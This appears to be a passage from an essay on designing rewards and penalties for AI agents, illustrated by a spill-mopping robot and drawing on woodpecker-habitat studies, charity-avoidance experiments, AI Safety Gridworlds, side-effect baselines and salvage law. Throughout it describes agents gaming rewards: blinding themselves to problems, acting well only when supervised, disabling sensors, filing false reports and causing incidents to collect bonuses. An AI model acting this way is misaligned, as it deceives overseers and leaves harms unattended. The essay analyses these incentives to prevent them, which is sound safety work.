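To test the prediction, Lueck and Michael used US Forest Service surveys of 1,199 privately owned forest plots in North Carolina. Surveyors visited each plot in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90, and owners harvested 385 of the plots between visits. Lueck and Michael counted the known woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each plot. They then compared harvests on plots with many colonies nearby to harvests on plots with few, allowing for the age and value of the timber, the kind of pine, the quality of the site and the type of owner.

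| Age of trees | Chance of harvest, no colonies within 15 miles | Chance of harvest, 171 colonies within 15 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 27.8% | 33.8% |
| 50 years | 44.1% | 50.9% |
| 70 years | 61.5% | 67.8% |

Owners in areas with many colonies also felled their trees 2.5 to 3.3 years earlier than owners in areas with few. Lueck and Michael think it more likely that a few owners changed their plans a lot than that everyone changed them slightly. If one owner in ten felled at 40 years instead of 70, the average would fall by three years. Ben Cone, a landowner known for his dispute with the authorities, began felling at 40 years instead of 80. Twelve colonies had already put 1,500 of his 7,200 acres off limits, and he felled early on land that was still unregulated.

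The effect is moderate, and the estimates for 10 and 15 miles are only about twice their standard errors. The estimate for 5 miles is not statistically significant. Lueck and Michael suggest that some of the plots closest to the birds may already have been regulated, so their owners could not fell any trees. The plots with many colonies nearby are concentrated in one area, the Sandhills, so any other local reason for felling early could look like an effect of the woodpeckers.

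### When the duty became lighter

The government later relaxed its rules, which provides a partial check. From 1992 it asked for about half as much old forest per colony. In 1995 it introduced Safe Harbor agreements in the Sandhills, under which an owner protects the birds already on the land and faces no further restrictions if more arrive. For the robot, this would be like a promise that new spills bring no new duties.

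In a draft paper, *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act*, Lueck and Michael (2004) found little sign of early felling in a survey of 530 owners covering 1993 to 1997. If a fixed feature of the Sandhills had caused the early felling of the 1980s, early felling should have shown up again in this survey, so the result favours the explanation based on the duty.

It doesn't settle the matter, because the survey differed from the earlier data in other ways. It contained less information about the timber, as Lueck and Michael acknowledge, and it covered only owners outside the timber industry. An earlier conference paper, *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (Michael 1998), had found that among private owners, only industrial ones responded to the risk of woodpeckers. If that is right, the later survey covered the owners least likely to fell early.

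The results also depend on the statistical method. Most owners had not yet felled their trees, so the researchers knew only that those trees would be older than their current age when harvested. With a method that allows for this, the woodpecker effect is significant in the 1980s and disappears in the 1990s. With ordinary regression, which Lueck and Michael regard as unsuitable for such data, the pattern reverses.

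The survey results for owners who sell pine needles as garden mulch fit the theory well. These owners can keep selling needles when woodpeckers are present, so the duty costs them less. They did not cut their trees early near the birds, and may have waited longer than other owners. They made up only 6% of the sample, or about 32 people.

Zhang's *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* also found that owners close to known or suspected woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut their timber, and to clear whole stands at once. In Texas, where building land could be regulated to protect the golden-cheeked warbler, owners could get a letter from the government confirming that their land was unsuitable for the bird. According to Lueck and Michael, such a letter reportedly raised the price of a parcel by as much as a quarter, which gives some idea of what escaping a duty can be worth.

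### How much the woodpecker lost

The main dispute is about the overall effect on the species. Lueck and Michael estimate that early felling in 1984–90 removed between about 5,000 and 15,000 acres of pine forest, which could have housed 25 to 76 colonies under ideal conditions. For comparison, private land in the Sandhills held 84 colonies in the early 1980s. But the Act also stopped owners who already had woodpeckers from felling their trees, and nobody knows how much forest that saved. Lueck and Michael therefore don't claim that the Act did more harm than good.

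Cato Institute's *Anti-Conservation Incentives*, a critique of the Act, cites four studies as powerful evidence that the law may be endangering species on private land. For the woodpecker in the 1980s, the harvest figures make it hard to dismiss early felling as a handful of well-publicized cases, as some writers have done. The figures are weaker evidence about other species, because Lueck and Michael expect less early destruction where a habitat is widely scattered, hard to destroy or poorly mapped.

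Removing the duty would remove the reason to avoid it, but the birds would also lose protection. According to Georgetown Law's *Habitat at Risk*, the government proposed a narrower definition of harm in April 2025. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Changes to What Harms Species Adds Risk in Logging Areas* said that, once the change was final, logging would count as harming two protected forest birds only if they were roosting in the trees at the time of felling. Owners would then have little reason to fell trees early, because the birds' arrival would hardly restrict felling later.

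### Is avoidance the lesser evil?

A designer might accept some avoidance because fewer triggers usually mean less harm. A robot rewarded for cleaning up spills can keep causing them, whereas the worst a penalized robot can do by avoidance seems to be to stop working. A household will also notice an idle robot sooner than it will notice that a robot is causing some spills on purpose. This argument is a good one when the robot itself would have caused the spills.

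The argument fails when the trigger is something people want. The Endangered Species Act is meant to increase the number of woodpeckers, but a landowner who kept them off their land reduced their own duties by leaving the species less habitat.

It can also fail for harmful events that happen whether or not the agent is there. Suppose someone spills something once a day while the rest of the household is out. A spill does 2 units of damage if the robot mops it up at once and 8 if it stays there until evening. If the robot stays in its dock to avoid the duty, the spill does 8 units of damage and the housework is left undone. If a robot rewarded with a bonus mops up the accidental spill, then causes and mops up two more, the total damage is 6 units. The bonus leads to more damage only if the robot causes at least four extra spills a day.

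## Events the agent can leave unnoticed

A robot that loses reward whenever it mops can avoid mopping without preventing spills, by not finding out about them. Whether this leaves it with more reward depends on what triggers the duty.

### Three ways to start a duty

An event-based duty starts when the spill happens, even if nobody has noticed it. A detection-based duty starts when the robot notices the spill. A report-based duty starts when an independent observer, such as a resident or a ceiling camera, reports the spill to the robot.

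The rule "if there is a spill, wipe it up within ten minutes" is detection-based in practice, despite its event-based wording, if the automaton's spill label comes from the robot's own camera. A puddle that the camera never captures then triggers no duty.

A designer who trains the robot in a simulator can take the label from the simulated floor, which makes the duty event-based. But the robot also observes the automaton's state, so it learns of each spill immediately and never has to look for one during training. In a real house, it would depend on another device for that signal.

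Under a report-based duty, the robot gains by being hard to reach. Amodei and colleagues also mention that their cleaning robot might hide when people are around so that no one can tell it about new types of mess.

### What a look is worth

Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that the kitchen floor is wet. As before, mopping lowers the agent's reward by 4, the penalty is 10, there is no bonus, and mopping never fails. For now, looking at the floor does not itself lower the reward.

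If the duty is detection-based, a robot that looks finds a puddle 30% of the time and mops it up, which lowers its reward by 1.2 on average. It loses nothing by not looking, so it doesn't look. Raising the penalty to 100 makes no difference, because a robot that never looks never has a duty to mop.

This result is unusual, since information normally can't hurt someone who makes good decisions. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a version of this for an agent that is unsure which reward function applies. On average, the agent does at least as well by learning the reward function before choosing a policy as by choosing first, because it could always ignore what it learned. The proof doesn't carry over to a detection-based duty, where looking changes the rewards. Once the robot has seen the puddle, it loses 10 in reward if it acts as though it hadn't.

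Now suppose the duty is event-based, and an independent observer catches a neglected spill with probability d. The robot's average results are

don't look: −0.3 × 10d = −3d

look and mop: −0.3 × 4 = −1.2

Looking and mopping is better when d is above 0.4. The chance of a spill cancels out, so the threshold is c/p. Below the threshold, the robot would leave a puddle even if it knew the puddle was there, so looking gains it nothing.

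If the duty is report-based and the observer notices spills with the same probability d, the robot loses 1.2d on average by waiting for a report. It would lose at least that much by looking for spills and mopping them up unprompted. The table compares the three duties when d is 0.8, with the robot's better option in bold.

| Duty | Doesn't look | Looks and mops |
|---|---|---|
| Event-based | −2.4 | **−1.2** |
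| Detection-based | **0** | −1.2 |
| Report-based | **−0.96** | −1.2 |

Looking usually costs something as well, because the robot has to stop what it is doing and go to the kitchen. If a look costs k and the chance of a spill is s, looking for spills under an event-based duty pays when

s(dp − c) > k

If looking lowers the agent's total reward by 0.3, the observer's chance of catching a neglected spill, d, has to exceed 0.5 instead of 0.4 for the penalty to work. If the chance of a spill is only 3%, dp has to exceed 14, but with a penalty of 10 it can't exceed 10 even if the observer catches every neglected spill. The rarer an event is, the harder it is to get an agent to look for it. That may be acceptable for spilled water but not for a gas leak. For a leak, the designer would need a much heavier penalty or a way of looking that lowers the agent's reward less.

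*Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies agents that incur a penalty for observing their rewards. It estimates the value of an observation by comparing an agent that has the information with one that doesn't, and notes that an agent should never accept the penalty to observe the reward of a state it can't avoid. Similarly, a robot that would neglect a puddle even if it saw it has no reason to accept a penalty for checking the floor.

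### A bonus makes the robot search, and lie

With a bonus of 10 and no penalty, every spill the robot finds is worth +6, so checking the kitchen floor is worth 1.8 before the deduction for looking. If that deduction is 0.3, the robot will check any room where the chance of a spill is above 5%. This is an advantage of bonuses when missing an event would be serious.

But if the robot's own report is enough to trigger the duty, it can report spills that never happened. Suppose the bonus is 10 and pretending to wipe a dry floor takes effort equivalent to 1. Each false report then gains the robot 9. If the household exposes half of the false reports and withholds the bonus for those, a false report still gains the robot 4 on average, and removing that gain would take a fine of 8 for each exposed report. False reports are also hard to expose because a floor looks the same after a real cleanup as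 after a pretended one, so somebody has to see the floor before the robot wipes it.

The neutral combination, a bonus of 4 with a penalty of 10, doesn't solve either problem. Finding a spill then gains the robot nothing, so even a little effort deters it from looking. A false report still gains it 3, because pretending to mop takes less effort than mopping.

### The tomato plants and the bucket

An early experiment produced agents that blinded themselves. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small grid worlds that test for safety problems. In one, an agent waters tomato plants by walking over them, and each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The agent earns reward for each tomato that appears to be watered. If the agent walks into a cell containing a bucket, the bucket goes over its head and every plant looks watered, even if it is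 dry. A separate score, hidden from the agent, counts the plants that really are watered.

The researchers trained agents with two algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, running each 20 times for a million steps and discarding the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms produced agents that earned high reward but did badly on the hidden score, because they altered what they saw instead of watering the plants. In the terms used for the robot, a dry plant is the trigger and watering is the response. The reward is a satisfaction encoding that depends on what the agent can see, so the agent loses nothing for a dry plant it doesn't notice.

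The experiment is weaker evidence of how far an agent would go to avoid seeing something, because the designers put the bucket in the grid and using it took the agent almost no effort. Leike and colleagues point out that the agent had no way to know that the bucket was a cheat rather than an ingenious solution, like a sprinkler that waters all the plants. But they cite a 2011 paper in which Ring and Orseau show that any reinforcement-learning agent is vulnerable to this problem, so better training on the same reward would not remove it.

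### People who avoid being asked

There is better evidence on how people behave when they can avoid an obligation by avoiding the event that triggers it. For example, many people feel obliged to give to a children's hospital only once a fundraiser asks, so they can avoid the obligation by not opening the door, even though the hospital needs the money either way.

For *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) sent fundraisers to 7,668 households near Chicago. Some households got no warning. Others got a doorknob flyer a day ahead that gave the hour of the visit, and some of these flyers also had a box to tick if the household did not want a visit. The group with the box was the smallest, with 1,070 households according to the AEA RCT Registry's *The Impact of Social Pressure on Charitable Giving in the United States*.

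Without a warning, 41% of households opened the door. The plain flyer lowered that share by 9% and the flyer with the box by 23%. The plain flyer did not reduce giving, perhaps because some people stayed at home to give. The box reduced the share of households that gave by 28% for a local children's hospital and by 40% for a little-known charity from another state. Nearly all the lost donations were of $10 or less.

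In the model that DellaVigna and colleagues fit to these results, refusing carries a penalty only if the fundraiser is standing there. They estimate that the penalty is equivalent to losing $3.75 for the hospital and $1.44 for the other charity. Someone who is out avoids it, just as the robot avoids a penalty for a puddle it hasn't seen. Only one household gave by mail or online, which suggests that people weren't just avoiding the interruption while still wanting to give.

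Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017), in *Avoiding the Ask*, put Salvation Army bell ringers at one or both main doors of a supermarket near Boston. Some rang the bell in silence, while others also made eye contact and said "please give today". When only one door had a bell ringer, hardly anyone avoided it if the bell ringer was silent, but nearly a third of the shoppers who would have used that door went through another if the bell ringer spoke. The spoken request also raised the number of givers by 55%. Because the words told shoppers nothing new about the charity, shoppers seem to have been avoiding the pressure to give rather than the knowledge that someone was collecting.

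The design had a serious flaw because Andreoni and colleagues did not count the shoppers who used a side door. They had to infer that number from the drop in traffic at the main doors. They had only 16 blocks of observations, but later counts with no bell ringers showed no similar drop at the same times of the week.

*Fair weather avoidance* (Trachtman, Steinkruger and colleagues, 2015), a replication at a supermarket in Anchorage, Alaska, found much less avoidance than in Boston. A fundraiser stood at one of two doors. On three days of normal weather, traffic through that door fell by 8.9%. On a fourth day, at about −18°C, it did not fall noticeably. This fits the idea that people avoid a request only when avoiding it is easy, though a single cold day could have been unusual in other ways. Trachtman and colleagues attribute much of the difference from Boston to the side door there, which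 made avoidance easier because it was close to the bell ringer.

### People who choose not to know

Laboratory studies of wilful ignorance are closer to the robot's decision about whether to look. Linh Vu describes the standard design in an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists. A participant chooses between $5 and $6. In one version, the participant knows that taking $5 gives a partner $5 as well, while taking $6 leaves the partner only $1. In the other, the participant doesn't know whether taking $6 leaves the partner $1 or $5, but can find out for free by clicking a button.

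*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 56 results from experiments of this kind, with 6,531 participants. When participants could choose whether to learn the consequences of their decision, 40% did not find out. 55% of participants made the generous choice when the experimenters told everyone the consequences, compared with 39% when participants had to click to see them.

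About 60% of people clicked, and about 62% of those were generous, 7 percentage points more than among people who were simply told. Those who clicked therefore account for roughly 37 of the 39 points, which means that the people who stayed ignorant almost always took the larger payment.

Some of this ignorance may not be strategic. In Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, the researchers acknowledge that some participants may just have failed to click. Big Think also notes that most participants came from Europe and the United States and made a single decision in a laboratory. Vu and colleagues explain the behaviour partly by people's wish to think well of themselves, which a trained robot may not share. The robot's reason not to look comes only from its rewards. Still, the studies show that making information free and easy to get is not enough to make people look when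 they would lose something by knowing.

### A sensor the robot doesn't control

A moisture sensor in the floor lets the designer make the duty event-based without relying on the robot to see the spill. With a penalty of 10, the sensor has to catch more than 40% of neglected spills, or a higher share if looking takes effort. It has to reach this rate in each place, not just on average. A sensor that catches every spill in the kitchen and none in the equally messy hall catches half of all spills, but the robot will look only in the kitchen.

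The robot also gains by disabling the sensor. If covering the sensor took no effort, the robot could stop looking and mopping and save 1.2 each time, the same amount it saves by not looking under a detection-based duty. The designer could penalize the robot whenever the sensor loses its signal, but then the robot would also lose reward during power cuts. Several sensors are harder to interfere with than one. Leike and colleagues describe a related idea by Everitt and others, in which an agent learns about the reward of a state from several sources and can discard readings that don't fit.

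### Inspections at random times

People can replace the sensor by checking the floor themselves, but the robot must not know when they will. In another grid world by Leike and colleagues, an agent can take a shortcut across a forbidden tile. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether the supervisor is there. Taking the shortcut reduces the agent's reward by 30 if the supervisor is present and carries no penalty otherwise. Both algorithms learned to take the shortcut only when the supervisor was absent. The researchers compare this to diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test.

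One suggested remedy is random inspections. If the agent in this grid could not tell whether the supervisor was present, taking the shortcut would bring an average penalty of 15. Each step carries a penalty of 1, so the shortcut would increase the agent's expected reward only if it saved more than 15 steps.

Inspections can be rare if the penalty is large, because the robot's choice depends only on dp, the chance of being caught times the penalty. Catching 5% of neglected spills with a penalty of 100 has the same effect as catching 50% with a penalty of 10. But at the 5% rate, a robot that never looks would receive a penalty only about once in 67 opportunities, which makes the penalty harder to learn from.

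Inspectors also have to work out how long a puddle has been there, since the robot may still have time to wipe up a fresh one. They will miss any spill that has dried or that a resident has wiped up.

### A standing duty to check

The designer can instead require the robot to inspect the kitchen every hour. The robot can't keep this duty from arising, because it arises on a schedule, whether or not there is a spill. If the robot must still mop only when it detects a spill, each check lowers its reward by 0.3 for looking and an average of 1.2 for mopping, so the penalty for skipping a check has to exceed 1.5.

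A log can show that the robot went to the kitchen, but not that it looked properly. The robot still loses 4 when it finds a puddle, so it gains by checking badly. Glancing from the doorway and missing half of the puddles reduces its average loss by 0.6. Hourly checks also leave a puddle on the floor for up to an hour, and more frequent checks leave less time for housework.

To test whether the robot is looking, the household could pour some of the spills itself and penalize the robot for each one it overlooks. If the robot can't tell these from accidental spills, the share that the household poured has the same effect as d. Even if looking took no effort, the household would have to pour more than 40% of all spills to make looking and mopping worthwhile with a penalty of 10, or more than 4% with a penalty of 100.

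## Distinguishing events the agent caused from events that befell it

A bonus for mopping up spills gives the robot a reason to look for them, but also a reason to cause them. If the designer could tell which spills the robot caused, they could reward it for mopping up after people and pets and penalize it for each of its own spills. The robot would then still have a reason to look for spills, but it would gain nothing by causing them.

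### How large the charge must be

Suppose the household traces a spill to the robot that caused it with probability d, and the robot then loses h. The robot still gains the trigger value T from the spill and gives up m to bring it about. On average, causing a spill is worth T − m − dh, so it doesn't pay when

dh > T − m

With a bonus of 10, the trigger value is 6. The robot loses 1 by tipping over a glass, so before any penalty it gains 5 from each spill it causes. To make causing spills a net loss, the penalty h for a traced spill has to exceed 10 if the household traces half of the robot's spills, and 100 if it traces one in twenty.

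The designer should impose a separate penalty, h, for causing a spill and keep the usual bonus for mopping and penalty for leaving the puddle. A robot that has tipped over a glass then loses h whether or not it mops, so it still has its usual reason to mop. If the designer instead cancels the bonus for spills the robot caused, a robot that the household has already caught has no reason to mop unless the penalty for leaving the puddle outweighs the effort.

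Cancelling the bonus is also a weak deterrent, because the robot can lose no more than b. Suppose the household finds out only after the robot has mopped. Cancelling the bonus is then enough only if

d > 1 − (c + m)/b

The household has to trace a larger share of the robot's spills as the bonus grows, more than half with a bonus of 10 and more than three quarters with a bonus of 20.

If the household blames the robot for one in ten of the spills the dog makes, an accidental spill is worth 6 − 0.1h to the robot. Any charge h above 60 makes that value negative and gives the robot a reason to keep away from accidental spills too. The usable range for the charge in this example is therefore between 10 and 60.

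The lower limit rises if the robot can cause spills in a way that is harder to trace. Suppose it can nudge a glass towards the edge of a shelf where the cat walks. This reduces its gain by 0.5, and the household traces the spill to the robot only one time in ten. The charge then has to exceed 55. The designer has to set h high enough to deter the method with the highest value of (T − m)/d, which may be a method the designer hasn't thought of.

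### What would have happened otherwise

A natural way to decide whether the robot caused a spill is to compare what happened with what would have happened under a default course of action, such as standing still. Under this rule, the robot caused the spill if the floor would otherwise have stayed dry. Research on side effects, the unintended changes an agent makes while doing its task, has tested several versions of this comparison.

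Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the task reward:

total reward = task reward − β × (difference from the baseline)

The baseline is the state of the world that the current state is compared with, and β sets the weight of the penalty. To measure the difference, the paper proposes relative reachability, which averages, over all possible states, how much harder each state is to reach now than it would be from the baseline. States that are easier to reach now count as zero. Breaking a hundred vases therefore carries a larger penalty than breaking one. The baseline determines which events count as caused by the agent, and each of the three baselines in the paper can create a new incentive.

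| Baseline | What the present is compared with | Incentive it can create |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | How things stood at the beginning | Stop other people from changing anything |
| Inaction | How things would be if the agent had done nothing all along | Undo the good effects of the task |
| Stepwise inaction | How things would be if the agent had done nothing at its last step | Leave delayed harm to run its course |

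Krakovna and colleagues trained simple Q-learning agents in small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a person, who eats it. The agent can reach its goal equally fast with or without touching the dish. With the starting-state baseline and relative reachability, it took the sushi off the belt, because it would have lost reward for the irreversible change of the sushi being eaten. Likewise, a robot that lost reward for every spill since the morning, whoever made it, would have a reason to take the milk away from the children.

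In another grid, the agent earned a reward of 50 for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Under the inaction baseline, the vase would have broken, so the agent was penalized at every later step for the vase being intact. The agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. This behavior depended on how the penalty measured differences as well as on the baseline. When the penalty covered only options the agent had permanently lost, lifting the vase was not penalized, and the agent left it off the belt.

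A penalty for spills has the same weakness under the inaction baseline. Suppose the cat knocks over a glass and the robot catches it. The robot can then pour the water on the floor without penalty, because the water would have spilled if the robot had done nothing. It then mops up and collects the bonus.

The stepwise baseline avoided both problems in these tests, but it can miss delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, doing nothing at the step just before the vase lands would not save it. The 2018 method therefore also forecasts where each action will lead, so that the agent loses reward when it drops the vase.

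Even with forecasting, an agent may have no reason to prevent harm it has set in motion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to open its front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent loses reward for this when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default, so the agent has no reason to go back and close it. An Alignment Forum post that Flo summarized for a newsletter gives a similar example with a car. After the car has accelerated, driving on at the same speed is the default, so the car gains nothing by braking for a pedestrian at a red light.

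The 2020 paper recommends measuring inaction from the start of the episode, which gives the agent a reason to close the door. To prevent harmful offsetting, it suggests rewarding the agent in every state where the vase is intact, rather than only once for lifting it. For tasks with occasional rewards, the Alignment Forum post also offers the option of restarting the inaction comparison each time the agent earns one.

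The same paper also tested the effect of comparing with a default baseline. Its agents earned extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable, which discourages side effects but also gives them a reason to save the sushi. Without the baseline, the agent interfered once per episode. It never interfered when the reward counted only tasks that would have been achievable by default. When a neural network estimated the values, the agent interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it.

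"Doing nothing" can be a poor default. If a robot carrying a full tray goes limp when it does nothing, every drink would spill by default, so the robot could tip out any of them without penalty. Krakovna and colleagues describe the same problem with a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means crashing, so the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car. "Keep the tray level" would be a better default for the robot, but the designer has to know the task to choose it.

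Chance makes the comparison even harder. In an example from the 2020 paper, a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere in those cases, and it should not break the vase in the other 90%. Comparing its behavior with an average over all visits can't achieve this, because the average is the same in both cases. The designer has to compare it with what would have happened on that visit. In a simulator, the designer can rerun the visit with the same random events and the agent standing still. Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

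### Whether another action would have made the event less likely

Alcaraz uses a test of responsibility that needs no default. It compares the agent's action with the other actions available at the time. The thesis applies it to exceptions that defeat a norm. For each action a in state s, the agent learns a score Q(s, a), where −1 means that the norm will be defeated and 0 that it will not. An agent that takes action a is responsible for the defeat if some other available action x has

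Q(s, x) > Q(s, a)

The robot is responsible for its exemption from mopping if it ran its battery down when it could have recharged, but not if the battery would have failed whatever it did. The agent keeps a record of its responsibility because it may not use the exemption until much later.

The thesis then builds three decision methods, called Lex, Lex-C and Lex-O, from separate learned scores:

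- **Violations:** acts against a norm that is in force.
- **Self-made excuses:** acts against a norm that the agent is responsible for defeating.
- **Goals:** how many of the designer's listed goals the agent can expect to reach.
- **Non-compliance:** acts against any norm, even one that an exception has defeated.
- **Reward:** the ordinary task reward.

The agent applies these scores in order instead of adding them together. It first keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then uses the next score to choose among those, and so on.

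| Method | Order in which the scores apply |
|---|---|
| Lex | Violations, self-made excuses, reward |
| Lex-C | Violations, self-made excuses, goals, non-compliance, reward |
| Lex-O | The same as Lex-C, but with a waiver for some self-made excuses |

Under Lex-O, the agent receives the waiver if it created the exception while pursuing a legitimate goal. It must have earlier taken an action that was the best way to reach a listed goal, kept violations to a minimum and was not expected to lead it to use an excuse it had created. The agent records that it took such an action and may use the exception later.

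In the thesis's six test cases, Lex was right four times, Lex-C five times and Lex-O every time, while the policy that maximizes reward was right only once. Lex went wrong when an obstacle blocked the road but a detour existed. The car had not caused the obstacle, so it drove on the pavement for the higher reward. Lex-C took the detour because it also counts excused non-compliance. Lex and Lex-C both went wrong with the electricity manager that shares power with its neighbors. They shared the power but didn't then buy more from the grid, because their own sharing had created the permission to buy. Lex-O's waiver let it share power and buy more.

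That last case depends on a judgement about what the manager ought to do. Alcaraz thinks it should reach both goals, but notes that anyone who disagrees can regard Lex-C as right in all six cases. When a method rated two paths equally good, Alcaraz reported the worse one, so lucky ties did not inflate the scores.

However, the tests are very small, each with one norm, a handful of states and no random events. Alcaraz built the cases from three yes-or-no questions: whether the agent caused the exception, whether a compliant route exists, and whether a second goal leads through the exception. The methods' scores depend on much the same questions. Six correct answers therefore show that Lex-O's rules fit together as intended, but not that an agent could learn to apply them in a busy house.

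### From exceptions to spills

To stop a robot from deliberately causing the events that trigger its duties, the learned score would have to track spills instead of exceptions, and the second criterion would count the spills the robot is responsible for. Because reward comes last, no bonus could make causing a spill worthwhile, and the designer would not have to calculate h.

But carrying a drink always makes a spill slightly more likely than leaving it in the kitchen. If avoiding spills ranked above everything except avoiding violations, the robot would never serve a drink. Ranking goals above avoiding spills would help, because the robot would then serve the drinks in whichever way spills least. The designer could also ignore small differences in risk. For settings with chance, Alcaraz mentions a version of the selection that accepts actions within a margin of the best. The robot would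 need a margin like this anyway, because scores learned from experience are rarely exactly equal, so a strict comparison would make it responsible for almost everything.

Spills also recur, whereas in the thesis an exception stays in place once it arises, so Alcaraz's score records the worst point on the path rather than a total. If the dog is bound to upset its water bowl eventually, every action scores −1. Because no alternative scores better, the robot doesn't count as responsible for any spill, even when it tips over a glass itself. To fix this, the score would have to add up the spills, as Alcaraz proposes for successive violations.

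### Salvage at sea

Salvage law has long paid people for responding to accidents, so it has had to deal with rescuers who caused the accident. *International Convention on Salvage*, a page by the UN's shipping agency (IMO), explains that a 1910 treaty followed the principle of "no cure, no pay", so a salvor who towed a damaged tanker away from a vulnerable coast but lost the ship and cargo got nothing.

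The treaty that replaced it, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1989 International Convention on Salvage* (1989), still requires a useful result for the ordinary reward. But if the ship threatened the environment, the salvor can now recover expenses even when the rescue fails. If the salvor prevented or reduced environmental damage, a tribunal can add up to 30% of those expenses, or up to 100% if it considers this fair. A similar rule for the robot would reward failed attempts only when the event is especially harmful.

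Several provisions also limit what a salvor could gain by creating or prolonging a danger:

- The reward cannot exceed the value of the property saved.
- A salvor earns nothing for work already due under a contract made before the danger arose.
- A tribunal can withhold some or all of the payment to the extent that the salvor's "fault or neglect" made the rescue necessary or harder.
- Fraud or other dishonest conduct can also cost the salvor the payment.

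As with the contract rule, a household robot should earn no bonus for steadying a glass that it let slide if keeping the tray level is already part of its job.

The fault rule cancels the bonus without adding a penalty. By the earlier calculation, this deters salvors from creating the danger only if tribunals detect such cases often enough, and the required detection rate rises with the reward. Any further penalty has to come from other laws, such as those against damaging ships.

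Landes and Posner (1978), in *Salvors, Finders, Good Samaritans, and Other Rescuers*, studied salvage alongside other kinds of rescue. They argued that penalties can drive rescuers away. Salvage law avoids this by offering a reward for rescuing property, and it uses the fault rule against people who might create the danger to collect the reward.

For human lives, the 1989 treaty instead requires every ship's master to help people in danger of being lost at sea, if the master can do so without serious danger to the ship and those on board. Under the treaty, the rescuer isn't entitled to payment from the people saved, but is entitled to a fair share of any payment for saving property or protecting the environment in the same accident. A master therefore has little to gain from putting anyone in danger, but some may still stay away to avoid the duty to help.

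### Carelessness

A robot can cause spills on purpose or by hurrying. In the earlier example, serving drinks for an evening earns a reward of 2. Hurrying gives a one-in-four chance of a spill, while taking care lowers the chance to one in ten but reduces the reward by 0.3. Suppose each spill is worth +6 because of the bonus, and the household traces every spill the robot makes.

If the robot loses h for each of these spills, it takes care when h is between 8 and 23 and refuses to serve when h is above 23. If it loses h only for spills it makes while hurrying, it takes care whenever h is above 4.8 and never refuses, however large h is. Lawyers call the first rule strict liability and the second negligence.

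The negligence rule needs a monitor that can tell whether the robot is hurrying or being careful. It also leaves a loophole, since the robot can walk slowly and then tip over a glass on purpose. The designer would need to count deliberate spills as breaches too, much as the salvage treaty covers fault as well as neglect.

### Several causes at once

Suppose the robot fills a glass to the brim and a guest knocks it. Overfilling the glass raises the chance of a spill from 10% to 40%, so if it spills, there is a 75% chance that a normally filled glass would not have. If the robot loses three quarters of the full charge, h, for each spill, its expected loss is 0.4 × 0.75h, or 0.3h, which equals the extra risk it created multiplied by the full charge. The salvage treaty's phrase "to the extent that" allows a similar partial reduction.

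An all-or-nothing rule, under which the robot loses h only when it more likely than not caused the spill, would work less well. The robot could fill glasses just full enough to raise the risk of a spill from 10% to 19%. The chance that it caused any given spill would be about 47%, so it would never lose h, and it would gain an average of 0.54 per glass from the extra spills.

One robot can also spill while another mops. A rule that only withholds the bonus from the robot that spilled doesn't stop them from taking turns, because the robot that mops didn't cause the spill. Penalizing the robot that spilled does stop them, if the expected penalty exceeds the 5 that the pair gains each time.

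### Failing to prevent a spill

Suppose the robot passes a glass that has a 30% chance of falling off the table. Moving the glass takes 0.5 in effort. By leaving it, the robot saves that effort and gains an average of 1.8 from the chance of a bonus, so the charge for a resulting spill would have to exceed about 7.7 to make moving the glass the better choice.

The test determines whether the robot is penalized. If the default is standing still, the robot receives no penalty because the glass would have fallen anyway. Under Alcaraz's test, the robot is responsible because moving the glass would have made the spill less likely. But by the same reasoning, it is also responsible for a spill in the kitchen while it was vacuuming a bedroom, if it could have gone to the kitchen and prevented it.

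In the discussion below the Alignment Forum post, one reader asked whether letting someone die through inaction should count against an agent. The reply was that the baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen. On that view, the agent's impact doesn't include a death that would have occurred if it had never been deployed. A designer who wants the robot to prevent spills must therefore specify precautions, such as moving any glass it sees at the edge of a table. Seeing the glass triggers this duty, so the robot can avoid the duty by not looking at the table.

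### Spills with a good reason

If the robot knocks over a jug while pulling a child away from the stove, it causes the spill under either test. A penalty of 10 would give it a reason to hesitate. A waiver like the one in Lex-O would remove that reason, as long as the designer listed the child's safety among the robot's goals.

The waiver also lets the robot earn bonuses from useful jobs that make a mess. Defrosting the freezer is a legitimate job that leaves water on the floor, but the robot could do it every day just to earn the bonus for mopping. Alcaraz's methods count each listed goal only once, so a goal the agent can achieve several times has to be listed as several goals. If the freezer needs defrosting twice a year, the designer would list two defrostings, and the robot would get no waiver for a third.

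## Payments that leave the agent indifferent to the event

The designer can try to make the robot indifferent to spills, whoever causes them, instead of tracing which ones it caused. One way is to give the robot a bonus that offsets the effort of mopping. Another is to reward it when the spill happens, before it has responded. Researchers have studied the second method most closely for machines with an off switch.

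### Paying when the event happens

Suppose the robot receives g as soon as there is a spill, whatever it does next, and loses p if it leaves the floor wet. It gets no bonus for mopping. Since the robot receives g whether or not it mops, only the penalty gives it a reason to mop. If the penalty is large enough, the designer can set the trigger value to zero by choosing

g = c + fp

With an effort of 4, a penalty of 10 and no failures, g is 4. The robot ends up with 0 if it mops and −6 if it doesn't. If one attempt in five fails, g rises to 6.

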